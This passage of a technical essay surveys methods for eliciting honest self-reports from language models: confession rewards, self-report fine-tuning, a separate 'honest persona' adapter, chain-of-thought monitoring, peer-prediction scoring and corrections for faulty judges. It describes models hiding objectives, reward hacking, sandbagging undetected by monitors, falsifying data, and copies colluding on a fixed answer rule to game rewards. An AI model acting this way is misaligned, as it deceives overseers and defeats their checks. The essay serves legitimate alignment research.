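So training on a few hundred admissions about school questions generalized to confessions of serious misconduct. Li and colleagues then varied the training data to find out why, and two of their results are relevant to confession rewards.

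In one variation, they trained the model only on the admissions and included the false answers as context, without training the model to produce them. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply on two tasks, and the model no longer revealed any details on any task. This is likely because GPT-4.1 already answered such follow-up questions with 99% accuracy, so there was little dishonesty to correct. Training it only to give false answers cut that accuracy to 72%, which left more dishonesty for training on admissions to correct. Similarly, if GPT-5 Thinking already confessed honestly on its training tasks, OpenAI's confession reward had little chance to teach it honesty under pressure.

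The other variation used very hard questions, which the model always got wrong and usually in the same way. Most of the effect disappeared when the training conversations labeled answers true or false according to the facts, against the model's own belief, and much of it came back when the labels followed the model's mistaken belief. The model mainly carried over the habit of saying what it believed. This is a problem for any judge that marks confessions against the facts, because such a judge rewards a model that made a mistake in good faith for admitting an error it doesn't think it made.

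Self-report fine-tuning uses no reward. The model copies examples, so no scoring formula makes honesty its best strategy, and nothing would preserve honest reporting if later reinforcement learning rewarded concealment. The method also needs cases where the developer knows what the model did, whereas OpenAI's judge can score confessions on any task. And it doesn't separate the answer from the report, because it deliberately trains the model to answer falsely.

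After that training, the model followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). Since the hidden objective and the order to keep it secret were both system instructions, some of the apparent honesty may just be weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, but they recommend tests in which an honest confession breaks no instruction. They also caution that the result may not extend to objectives a model learned in training rather than read in a prompt.

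### A separate persona for reports

Dietz and colleagues remove the problem of shared weights by putting the reporter in a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that a developer can turn on or off. The main model answers with the adapter off. The program then turns the adapter on and inserts a marker and an instruction to review the answer, and an "honest persona" writes a review that ends in a verdict of pass or fail. The program deletes the review before the conversation continues, so the main model never reads it. Training the persona therefore can't make the answers worse, and a developer can make the persona as suspicious as she likes.

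True reviews for the persona to learn from are hard to find, because nobody can see what the model was thinking. Dietz and colleagues had an outside model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, write each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one biased. If the task was to give feedback on an essay, the biased prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. Claude then saw the model's responses under both prompts, so it could tell whether the biased prompt had affected the answer and write the review accordingly. After filtering, 28,321 training examples on 11 topics remained.

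The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to please a reward model with invented preferences, such as a liking for country populations in brackets, and to deny doing so. An outsider who reads the answers has no way of knowing that these habits are worth points. Half the responses in the test contained such a habit and half were clean:

| Reviewer | Faulty responses detected (%) | Clean responses passed (%) | Average (%) |
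|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Best honest persona | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |

Dietz and colleagues summarise this as 96% accuracy against a baseline near 0%, but that compares the persona's average with the altered model's detection rate. The altered model's own average is 50%, because it passes everything. The result is still strong. A second persona, trained without any examples of reward hacking or related topics, reached the same average as the first. Many of the reviews also described the invented preferences correctly, although some of those still ended in a pass because the persona argued that the behaviour was legitimate in that case. However, each version was trained only once.

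The comparison with ordinary Llama partly answers Barak and colleagues' question about the value of self-knowledge. Ordinary Llama and the persona read the same text, but the persona found twice as many faults because it could draw on what the altered model had learned. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned model revealed fewer details when it had to account for a conversation produced by the original GPT-4.1.

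The benefit may come more from knowledge stored in the weights than from the internal states behind a particular answer. In one variant, Dietz and colleagues kept the adapter off while the model read the earlier conversation, so the persona worked from exactly the states that had produced the answer. Average accuracy was lower, at 85% to 87%, but this variant also limits what the adapter can learn about the earlier text, which could also explain the drop.

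The persona was very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the persona no hidden knowledge to report. Honest confusion limits confessions in the same way, because a model can't confess to an error it doesn't know it made.

Split personality training separates the report from the answer more completely than OpenAI's method does, but it also drops the reward for honesty. The persona learns to reproduce reviews written by an outside model. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that if those reviews could be written from the answer alone, the persona would most easily learn to imitate an outside reader. The paired prompts make this harder, though they accept that some reliance on surface clues is unavoidable. The persona also learns the outside model's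 mistakes, because training doesn't reward it for contradicting a review, even when it has the information to tell that the review is wrong.

### Confessions and the model's written reasoning

Developers can already look for misconduct in another way, by reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In the earlier example of the letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model confessed that the counts were wrong. Its chain of thought shows how the fault came about, because there the model noted that exact counts would be hard to ensure and decided to approximate.

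Barak and colleagues regard confessions and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. Training rewards confessions for honesty but rewards a chain of thought only for helping with the task, which makes the chain of thought a more open-ended source. It can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while a model could answer every question in its confession honestly without mentioning that problem. Confessions also come after the model has acted, too late to stop a harmful action. But they don't depend on readable reasoning, and OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought.

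In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, either with the chain of thought or in place of it. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers think tests of reward hacking would be a fairer comparison, because several of these tests were for whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, and a confession wouldn't list that as a fault.

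Confessions have become more important because newer models can reveal less in their reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating reasoning and better able to control what it writes. Telling it about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. It could also underperform on purpose when instructed to, without the monitors detecting it. Confessions may not fill that gap yet, since Barak and colleagues' test of sandbagging showed an apparent decline after training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. If so, avoiding such pressure isn't enough to keep the reasoning revealing, which strengthens the case for training models with a reward for honesty in a separate report.

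Models may still answer later questions untruthfully. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. These were ordinary questions rather than requests for a confession, so they don't test OpenAI's method, but the method would need to work in cases like these.

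It is unclear whether OpenAI has used confession training in a released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls for ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought, but neither it nor the system card's description of how OpenAI trained Astra's values mentions confessions. OpenAI says the alternatives it is investigating include training that makes models easier to monitor without teaching them to hide their reasoning, and monitoring the model's internal activations.

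## Scoring reports against other models when no answer is known

A confession reward needs a judge that accepts true accounts more often than false ones. If a question is too hard for every available judge, a developer may only be able to compare a model's answer with other models' answers. Rewarding simple agreement would encourage popular mistakes because, as *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) points out, it doesn't encourage participants who expect to be in the minority to answer truthfully.

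Peer prediction methods instead reward an answer for helping to predict the other answers. Researchers developed these methods for people, for example to reward honest product reviews, and have since applied them to language models.

### Predicting the next report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; published 2005) gives an example with two equally common kinds of product, good and poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. A buyer who has a bad experience will think the product is probably poor, but she will still see a 54% chance that the next buyer has a good experience. If the website paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would report a good experience.

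In their method, the website turns each report into a forecast of the chance that the next buyer has a good experience, which is 71% after a good report and 54% after a bad one. It scores this forecast against the next buyer's report with a proper scoring rule. The unhappy buyer believes the chance is 54%, so she does best by sending the report that produces that forecast. Under the log score, she averages −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she doesn't.

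This argument assumes that the next buyer is honest, so honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. The website must also know how common each kind of product is and how often each kind satisfies its buyers. If a buyer knows something relevant that the website's forecast leaves out, she may distort her report to correct the forecast. Miller and colleagues suggest letting her report that information too.

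Buyers can also score higher in a dishonest equilibrium. If they all report a good experience whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. They also avoid the effort of forming an opinion. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023), in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, note that participants in an online experiment by Gao and colleagues coordinated on such reports.

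### Answers that are more common than predicted

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method for surveys that doesn't require the scorer to know the probabilities of different answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the other respondents' answers will divide. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the share that another respondent predicted for it. The prediction receives a separate log score.

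Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty per cent of respondents wrongly say yes, and they expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 40% correctly say no, but they expect 75% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. "No" is much more common than people predicted, so it scores 0.60 on average and "yes" scores −0.26, whereas a reward for agreement would have favored "yes".

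The method favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than other people do. In the example, those who say no predict that 25% will say no, and the others predict 20%. A respondent therefore expects her own opinion to be more common than predicted, even if she thinks few people share it.

According to Schoenebeck and Yu, honesty is an equilibrium here and earns a higher reward than any other equilibrium, except those in which everyone relabels the answers. But the proof requires infinitely many interchangeable respondents who start from the same beliefs and receive independent evidence about the truth. Later versions work with small groups, but most of them don't guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward.

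### Learning from many similar questions

*Multi-task* methods ask participants only for answers, not predictions, and use a batch of questions to learn how participants' answers are related. A simple version gives one point if two participants agree on the same question and takes one away if one participant's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question. Suppose two honest models agree on 80% of yes/no questions and each says "yes" and "no" equally often. They score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average. If both always say "yes", they score 1 − 1 = 0.

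For yes/no questions, this kind of scoring makes honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) worked out when that remains true with more than two possible answers. Schoenebeck and Yu stress that the method relies on the questions being similar and on participants using the same strategy for all of them. For example, two people might agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, so a formula fitted to all films would be wrong for both genres. A language model that answers questions from many fields could cause the same problem.

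### Source, target and expert

Schoenebeck and Yu's method works with a single question and three participants. The *source* and the *target* each give an answer. The *expert* predicts the target's answer twice, before and after seeing the source's answer. In one version, the source's reward depends on how much its answer improved the prediction. The basic quantity, with probabilities supplied by the expert, is

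log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Take the two models that agree 80% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives "yes" and "no" 50% each. Afterwards it gives 80% to the source's answer. If the target agrees, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and if it disagrees, the source earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. An honest source therefore averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. Other strategies give:

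| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both models answer honestly | 0.19 |
| The source always says "yes", and the expert takes this as honest | −0.22 |
| The source always says "yes", and the expert has learned this | 0 |
| The source inverts its answers, and the expert takes them as honest | −0.64 |
| The source inverts its answers, and the expert has learned this | 0.19 |
| Both models invert their answers | 0.19 |

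The honest score of 0.19 is the *mutual information* between the two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Altering an answer without new information can't raise it, so honest reporting scores at least as high as any other equilibrium that starts from the same answers. But swapping yes and no loses no information, because the swap can be undone. Two models that both swap still agree 80% of the time and get the same score. As Schoenebeck and Yu note, a method that doesn't know the participants' beliefs in advance can't make honesty score strictly higher than such relabelling.

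The method guarantees that honesty is a strict equilibrium, so a participant who lies while the others are honest gets a lower reward. It also guarantees that the three participants' total reward is higher when all are honest than in any other equilibrium, except those in which they merely relabel the answers. To achieve this second guarantee, Schoenebeck and Yu subtract three times the score of the expert's initial prediction from the source's reward, which offsets the expert's reward. The designer does not need to know how the answers are related, but all three participants must know this and agree about it.

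Using the log score matters more here than it did for stated confidences. Schoenebeck and Yu also have a version that rewards the target when the source's answer makes the target's own answer easier to predict. The target does best by being honest under the log score, but they found a case where the Brier score gives the target 0.088 for honesty and 0.099 for misreporting one of its three possible answers.

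### Language models in all three roles

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the source version to language models. Their procedure for each question is:

1. Several *participant* models write an answer, including their reasoning.
2. For each pair of participants, one acts as the source and the other as the target.
3. An expert model sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. The program computes the log probability that the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer.
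4. The program repeats this without any of the source's answers, and the difference between the two log probabilities is the source's score.
5. Each participant's final score is its average over all targets and experts.

The program trains the model by pairing the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and making the model more likely to write the first than the second. This technique, *direct preference optimisation*, needs only a ranking of the answers.

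Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that participants and experts all share the same beliefs about how answers are related. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. They state this for experts too, but their proof covers only participants, and the claim is false for experts. If every participant always says "yes", an expert can predict each answer perfectly and score 0, the highest possible log score. In the 80% example, it would score −1.19 when everyone is honest. Schoenebeck and Yu's threefold subtraction dealt with this problem in the total, but Qiu and colleagues dropped it to make the scores more stable. The problem matters only if a developer also trains the experts on their scores and the experts can influence what the participants do.

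Models trained on different data won't share the same beliefs, so the second theorem allows beliefs to vary. It assumes that the beliefs of participants and experts are independent draws from one population, and that they don't differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if the number of participants n and the number of experts m are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

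Here ε is the most a model could gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, and L₀ limits how far apart two models' probabilities for an answer can be, both on a logarithmic scale. The theorem applies to a variant of the procedure that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

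Suppose each question has four options and every model always gives each option at least a 1% chance. In the worst case, the theorem's formula requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that lying gains no more than 0.1. For comparison, honesty earned 0.19 in the earlier example. The method may work with far fewer models, but only experiments can show whether it does.

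### Undoing training in deception

In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had instructions to answer deceptively. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one-sixtieth as many parameters as each participant. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and withheld the answer keys from the training program.

Fine-tuning Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it next on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction recovered most of the loss. Ranking the answers with an ordinary judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 recovered less, whether the judge was the 135M model or a 7B one.

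The expert provided a useful reward despite its small size, but three of the four participants were honest, undamaged copies of the model, so the rankings could draw on a majority of good answers. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama that had not first learned to deceive. The experiment therefore supports using peer prediction to restore truthful answers a model could already give, but offers little evidence that it can teach a model to be more truthful than its peers.

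### When a small expert beats a judge

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores alone distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, because they tended to accept its answers. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size.

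Their explanation is that a strong expert can work out most of the target's answer alone, so the source's answer adds little. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms the expert's predictions more and gets a lower score.

For telling right answers from wrong ones, an ordinary judge was the better choice if it was large enough. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between scores and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

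| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, and they report a correlation of 0.50 between average scores and average accuracy across subjects. Neither point explains why the score from a 7B expert was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The correlation also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

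Size doesn't fully predict how well an expert ranks participants. In another test, Qiu and colleagues gave each question to an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model and counted how often the honest copy scored higher. A 360M expert ranked 3B participants correctly 80% of the time, as expected from the theory of size gaps. But a 7B expert did equally well with 1.5B participants, and a 3B expert ranked 7B participants correctly only 44% of the time, worse than chance.

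Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and choosing the best. The method therefore still needs some known answers, and the developer has to assume that the best expert on those questions is also the best on questions nobody can check. It also takes more compute than using a judge. Scoring two 8B participants on the full set with a 7B expert took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 for judging one such model.

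The paper is inconsistent about whether experts have to be honest. The main text says they don't and presents this as an advantage, but the caption to the method diagram assumes they are. In theory, rewarding experts by the log score makes honest predictions their best strategy. In the experiments, Qiu and colleagues did not reward or train the experts, and relied instead on the observation that weak models tend not to deceive. The results therefore come from experts that were honest, or at least had no reason to lie.

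### Collusion and shared mistakes

The theorems show that a model can't gain by being the only one to lie, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't cover groups that lie. In a first test, they instructed one, two or three of four Llama participants to deceive. With a 7B expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were.

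The 360M expert did better. Honest answers outscored deceptive ones when there were one or two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. By that measure, honesty scored higher overall in every mixture.

Each of these deceivers followed its own instructions without coordinating its lies with the others, so they weren't really colluding. Models that coordinated better could get much higher rewards. Suppose two models ignore the content of yes/no questions and say "yes" only when the question has an even number of words. They always agree, so once the expert has learned this, each gets a reward of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, more than three times the honest reward. The theorems don't rule this out because they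 cover only models that alter their own answers, not models that base their answers on something else.

People would have to arrange such a scheme, and each would worry that the others wouldn't follow it. Copies of one model in training might develop it without arranging anything. If a developer keeps updating the model and uses its copies as participants, every update changes all of them at once, so the scheme could develop even though a copy would lose by changing alone. This couldn't happen in Qiu and colleagues' training because the participants had written all the answers beforehand. A developer could also collect the answers beforehand, or use participants that she isn't training, but fixed participants may stop being useful peers as the model improves.

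Even without collusion, honest models can share a mistake. In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, right or wrong. Suppose three of four models have learned the same misconception, and the expert still expects any two answers to agree 80% of the time. The model with the right answer disagrees with the other three and scores −0.92. Each mistaken model agrees with two others and disagrees with one, for an average score of 0.01. Training on these scores would make the right answer less likely.

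Qiu and colleagues reply that their method doesn't just measure similarity to the majority. They repeated the tests with three honest and three deceptive models from different families (Mistral, Llama and Gemma), and small experts again did well. They got similar results with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to. These results are a good answer to the worry that the method only works on copies with an honest majority. But they don't cover models that honestly share a false belief, because the deceptive models tested had a truthful answer available to them.

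A correct minority could still win if its answer helped the expert to predict the others' mistakes. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, and their participants write 300 to 1,000 words, which is enough room to explain the mistake. But the expert would have to understand the explanation, and a 135M model often may not. The Truth Serum handles such cases more directly by asking each respondent what the others will say. Popular misconceptions probably do the most harm in general knowledge, which fits the negative correlation there, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

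### Could this reward confidence reports or confessions?

Qiu and colleagues scored answers rather than statements about those answers. To score a stated confidence in the same way, a designer could check whether a second model gives the same answer and apply the Brier score to the result. But a model would then score best by reporting the chance that the two models agree, rather than the chance that its answer is right. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes/no question and their errors are independent. The probability that both are right or both are wrong is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the best report is 58%. If they shared nearly all their errors, the best report would be close to 100%.

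Miller and colleagues' method suggests a correction. If the second model is right with probability r, a confidence of q in a yes/no answer implies a chance of agreement of

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

The designer can score this number instead of q. With q = r = 0.7 it is 0.58, so the model now does best by reporting its true confidence of 70%. But the designer has to know r for questions of that difficulty, and the errors have to be independent. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the correction will reward overconfidence. *Collective Revelation* describes a mechanism for the related problem of getting truthful estimates from experts when no answer is known and some experts are better informed than others.

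Confessions are harder to score against other models because they concern what one model did, and the others may have no independent evidence about it. A designer could have a second model review the work, then reward the confession if it helps an expert predict whether the reviewer reports a fault.

Suppose reviewers report a fault in 30% of all cases, in 60% of those where the model confesses, and in 15% of those where it denies any fault. The model then commits a well-hidden fault that a reviewer has a 10% chance of reporting. A confession earns ln(0.6/0.3) if the reviewer reports the fault and ln(0.4/0.7) if not, for an average of −0.43. A denial averages 0.11. Peer prediction would therefore reward a model for admitting faults that others can see but penalise it for admitting those only it knows about, which a developer most needs to hear about.

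Instead of using reviewers, the designer could compare many attempts at the same task. Each attempt would end with a confession and a prediction of how many other attempts would confess to the same shortcut, and the Truth Serum would reward admissions that were more common than predicted. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) provides a partial precedent with people. The Truth Serum is meant for questions about private matters such as opinions, tastes and behaviour, but the paper's several studies mainly asked what respondents recognised. Human respondents differ in what they have done, so their predictions differ too. But copies of one model might all take the same shortcut and make the same prediction, so no answer would be more common than predicted, and admissions and denials would both earn nothing.

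## What the judge's mistakes do to honest reporting

Proofs that a reward favours honest confidence reports usually assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Tan and colleagues, for example, assume that every question has well-defined right answers and that the training program always recognises them. In practice, the judge is often a *rule-based verifier*, a script that extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses such a verifier's verdicts to reward answers and to train confidence, so a wrong verdict distorts both.

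*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a verifier that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. Language-model judges tend to make the opposite mistake. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges such as OpenAI's older GPT-4o accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began "Let's solve this problem step by step".

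### The best report under a faulty judge

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. Suppose the judge marks right answers wrong at rate a and wrong answers right at rate b, whatever the answer looks like. The judge then accepts the answer with probability

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

The training program scores the report against the judge's verdict, so under a proper scoring rule the best report is this probability rather than p.

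With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the best report is 0.2 + 0.7p. A model that is 90% likely to be right should report 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and one that is 10% likely to be right should report 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The best report ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and matches the model's belief only when that belief is two-thirds.

The reports keep their order, so AUROC is unaffected, but their values are wrong. The developer may not notice, because calibration looks perfect when she measures it with the same judge, which accepts 83% of the answers to which the model assigns 83%.

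The judge's errors do less harm to the reward for the answer itself. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, right answers still earn more from this judge, averaging 0.9 against 0.2 for wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model this kind of training mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. They find that if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors slow learning but don't change the end result. If it accepts wrong answers more often, accuracy falls to zero. When they added artificial errors to the verdicts in a Python programming task, a 3-billion-parameter model got better or worse as predicted.

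The combined reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty still favours the best answer. Its highest average is now the square of the acceptance probability, which rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1. So training with a judge that has fixed error rates can teach a model to give its best answers while misstating its confidence.

### A score that corrects for known error rates

If the designer knows a and b, she can restore honesty by changing the score. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores that a report of q should get for a right and a wrong answer. She needs two new scores, A for when the judge accepts the answer and R for when it rejects it, which give the intended scores on average:

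(1 − a)A + aR = S(q, 1)

bA + (1 − b)R = S(q, 0).

Solving these equations gives

A = [(1 − b)S(q, 1) − aS(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R = [(1 − a)S(q, 0) − bS(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen took this correction from earlier work on learning from mislabelled data. On average, the corrected score equals the intended score whether the answer is right or wrong, so a report has the same expected score as it would with a perfect judge. The derivation doesn't require S to be a scoring rule, so it also works for a combined reward.

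If the error rates are the same and the score is the negative of the Brier penalty, a report of 90% scores about +0.104 when the judge accepts the answer and −1.039 when it rejects it. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 0.104 − 0.1 × 1.039 = −0.01, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 0.104 − 0.8 × 1.039 = −0.81. These averages equal the ordinary Brier scores.

The designer could also train on the uncorrected verdicts and convert the reports afterwards, by subtracting b and dividing by 1 − a − b. This turns 0.83 back into 0.9. It is simpler, but the model's own reports would still be wrong.

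The correction makes the score noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the score's variance grows with 1/(1 − a − b)². Detecting the score penalty for reporting 80% instead of 70% takes about 84 answers with a perfect judge, about 175 with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and about 2,500 with both rates at 0.4. If a + b = 1, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so no formula can recover any information about correctness from its verdicts.

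A bounded rule is safer here as well. Under the corrected log score, the reward for an accepted answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. Very large losses on rejected answers balance this on average, but a model that happened to have few of its answers rejected would get a huge reward for claiming certainty.

Cai and colleagues apply the same correction to the right-or-wrong reward for answers. With our error rates, an accepted answer earns 1.14 instead of 1, and a rejected one earns −0.29 instead of 0. They point out that standard GRPO would cancel this change, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same values with or without the correction, so they put the corrected rewards directly into the update. Correcting a confidence score wouldn't cancel, because it changes how different reports compare. Dividing by the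 standard deviation could still cause the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found, though.

### Unknown error rates

A designer who gets the rates wrong will train the model to a different report. If she assumes rates of a′ and b′, the best report is the true acceptance probability minus b′, divided by 1 − a′ − b′, and cut off at 0 or 1. When the true rates are a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the results are:

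| Assumed a′ | Assumed b′ | Best report at a true 90% | Best report at a true 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 91% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 88% | 0% |

Overestimating either error rate by 10 points can make the model report certainty when it has a one in ten chance of being wrong. At the upper end of the scale, that is arguably worse than no correction. Cai and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in the accuracy of trained models. This correction still worked well when they underestimated the error rates but got worse as they overestimated them.

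Published error figures can mislead here because they may not measure a, the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics training set in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based verifier rejected were right. The value of a also depends on how many answers the verifier accepts. Suppose it never accepts a wrong answer, and 38% of the answers it rejects are right. Then a is about 0.28 if the verifier accepts half of all answers, and about 0.77 if it accepts only a tenth.

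To estimate a, the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language-model judge during training and count how many it accepts. One of their methods for training answers needs only a. Confidence reports also require b, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer. If a is 0.1, for example, an acceptance rate of 83% corresponds to a 90% chance of being right when b is 0.2, and 92% when b is zero.

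Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, estimate both rates without an answer key, using how often one, two and three independent reports on the same question are all "yes". Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right and three judges all have a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Each judge accepts 62% of answers, any given pair both accept 50.2%, and all three accept 44.1%. Only one pair of error rates fits these numbers if we also know whether more than half of the answers are right.

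Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts, and its scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy better than scores from other methods that work without known outcomes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes how a forecasting project used the method to score predictions on questions that would never be resolved.

But the method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If three judges always made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero. Copies of one language model come close to making the same mistakes, and different models may too. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

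### Error rates that depend on the question

Even if the designer knows the judge's average error rates exactly, the correction fails when the error rates differ between kinds of question and the model can tell the kinds apart. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the questions are similar and that, given the truth, the judge's errors are independent of what the reporter knows.

Suppose b is 0.2 for all answers, but a is 0.05 for answers in a plain format and 0.45 for answers in an awkward one. If the two formats are equally common among right answers, the average a is 0.25. Now take a model with a 70% chance of being right in either format:

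| Format | Best report, no correction | Best report, corrected with average rates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73% | 95% |
| Awkward | 45% | 45% |

The correction leaves one report far too low and makes the other far too high. A user would conclude that the plain answers are twice as reliable, when there is no difference.

Cai and colleagues used these error rates in a stress test of training for accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training on the faulty verdicts reduced the average to 18%, while training with either of their two corrections raised it to 31% or 32%. So a correction designed for fixed rates can still work for answers when the rates vary.

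The fall to 18% also shows a limit of Rad and colleagues' result. The judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones in both formats, so if its errors had depended solely on whether an answer was correct, they should only have slowed the model's learning.

Real verifiers vary in this way. Xin compared several with human labels on 5,556 answers. A verifier that ignored differences in spacing agreed with the humans on 95% of answers written as fractions, but on only 60% of answers that included a unit. The sample deliberately included many disputed answers, so ordinary error rates would be lower. No verifier was best for every kind of answer. A designer could estimate separate error rates for each kind, but she would have to know which differences matter and have enough labelled answers of each kind.

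The judge's error rates can also change during training. Xin cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that rule-based verifiers reject more right answers as models get stronger, because stronger models write right answers in more varied ways. A correction based on rates from the start of training would then underestimate *a* by the end, and the model would learn to understate its confidence.

### When an honest confession scores better than a lie

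Suppose an accepted confession earns 1 point and an admission does not reduce the task reward, as in OpenAI's method. If a model has detected its own fault, admitting it earns a higher expected reward than denying it only if h, the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, exceeds d, the chance that the judge accepts a false denial.

Even a poor judge can meet this condition. A judge that accepts 60% of false denials still favours honesty if it accepts 80% of honest admissions, while one that accepts only 10% of false denials favours lying if it rejects nearly all admissions. Rad and colleagues found the same condition for answers, with right and wrong answers in place of honest and false reports. Their model suggests that a small advantage for honesty would be enough, given sufficient training.

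Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect h to be higher. A model that did something wrong on purpose can easily provide evidence of it, for example by quoting the line of code that tricks the test. The judge can also easily verify an admission, because it only has to check the one fault the model names, whereas it has to search the whole answer to reject a false denial. Barak and colleagues add that more blatant and deliberate misbehaviour should be easier to prove.

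The second reason matters more because it explains how a judge that has missed a fault in the answer can still reward a confession of it. If the confession denies the fault, the judge will probably miss it again, so d is high. But an admission directs the judge to the fault. Honesty then earns more reward if this makes the judge more likely to accept the admission than to miss the fault after a denial.

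Some faults are still hard to confirm even after a model admits them. If a model says it underperformed on purpose, the judge accepts or rejects the admission mostly based on how plausible it seems.

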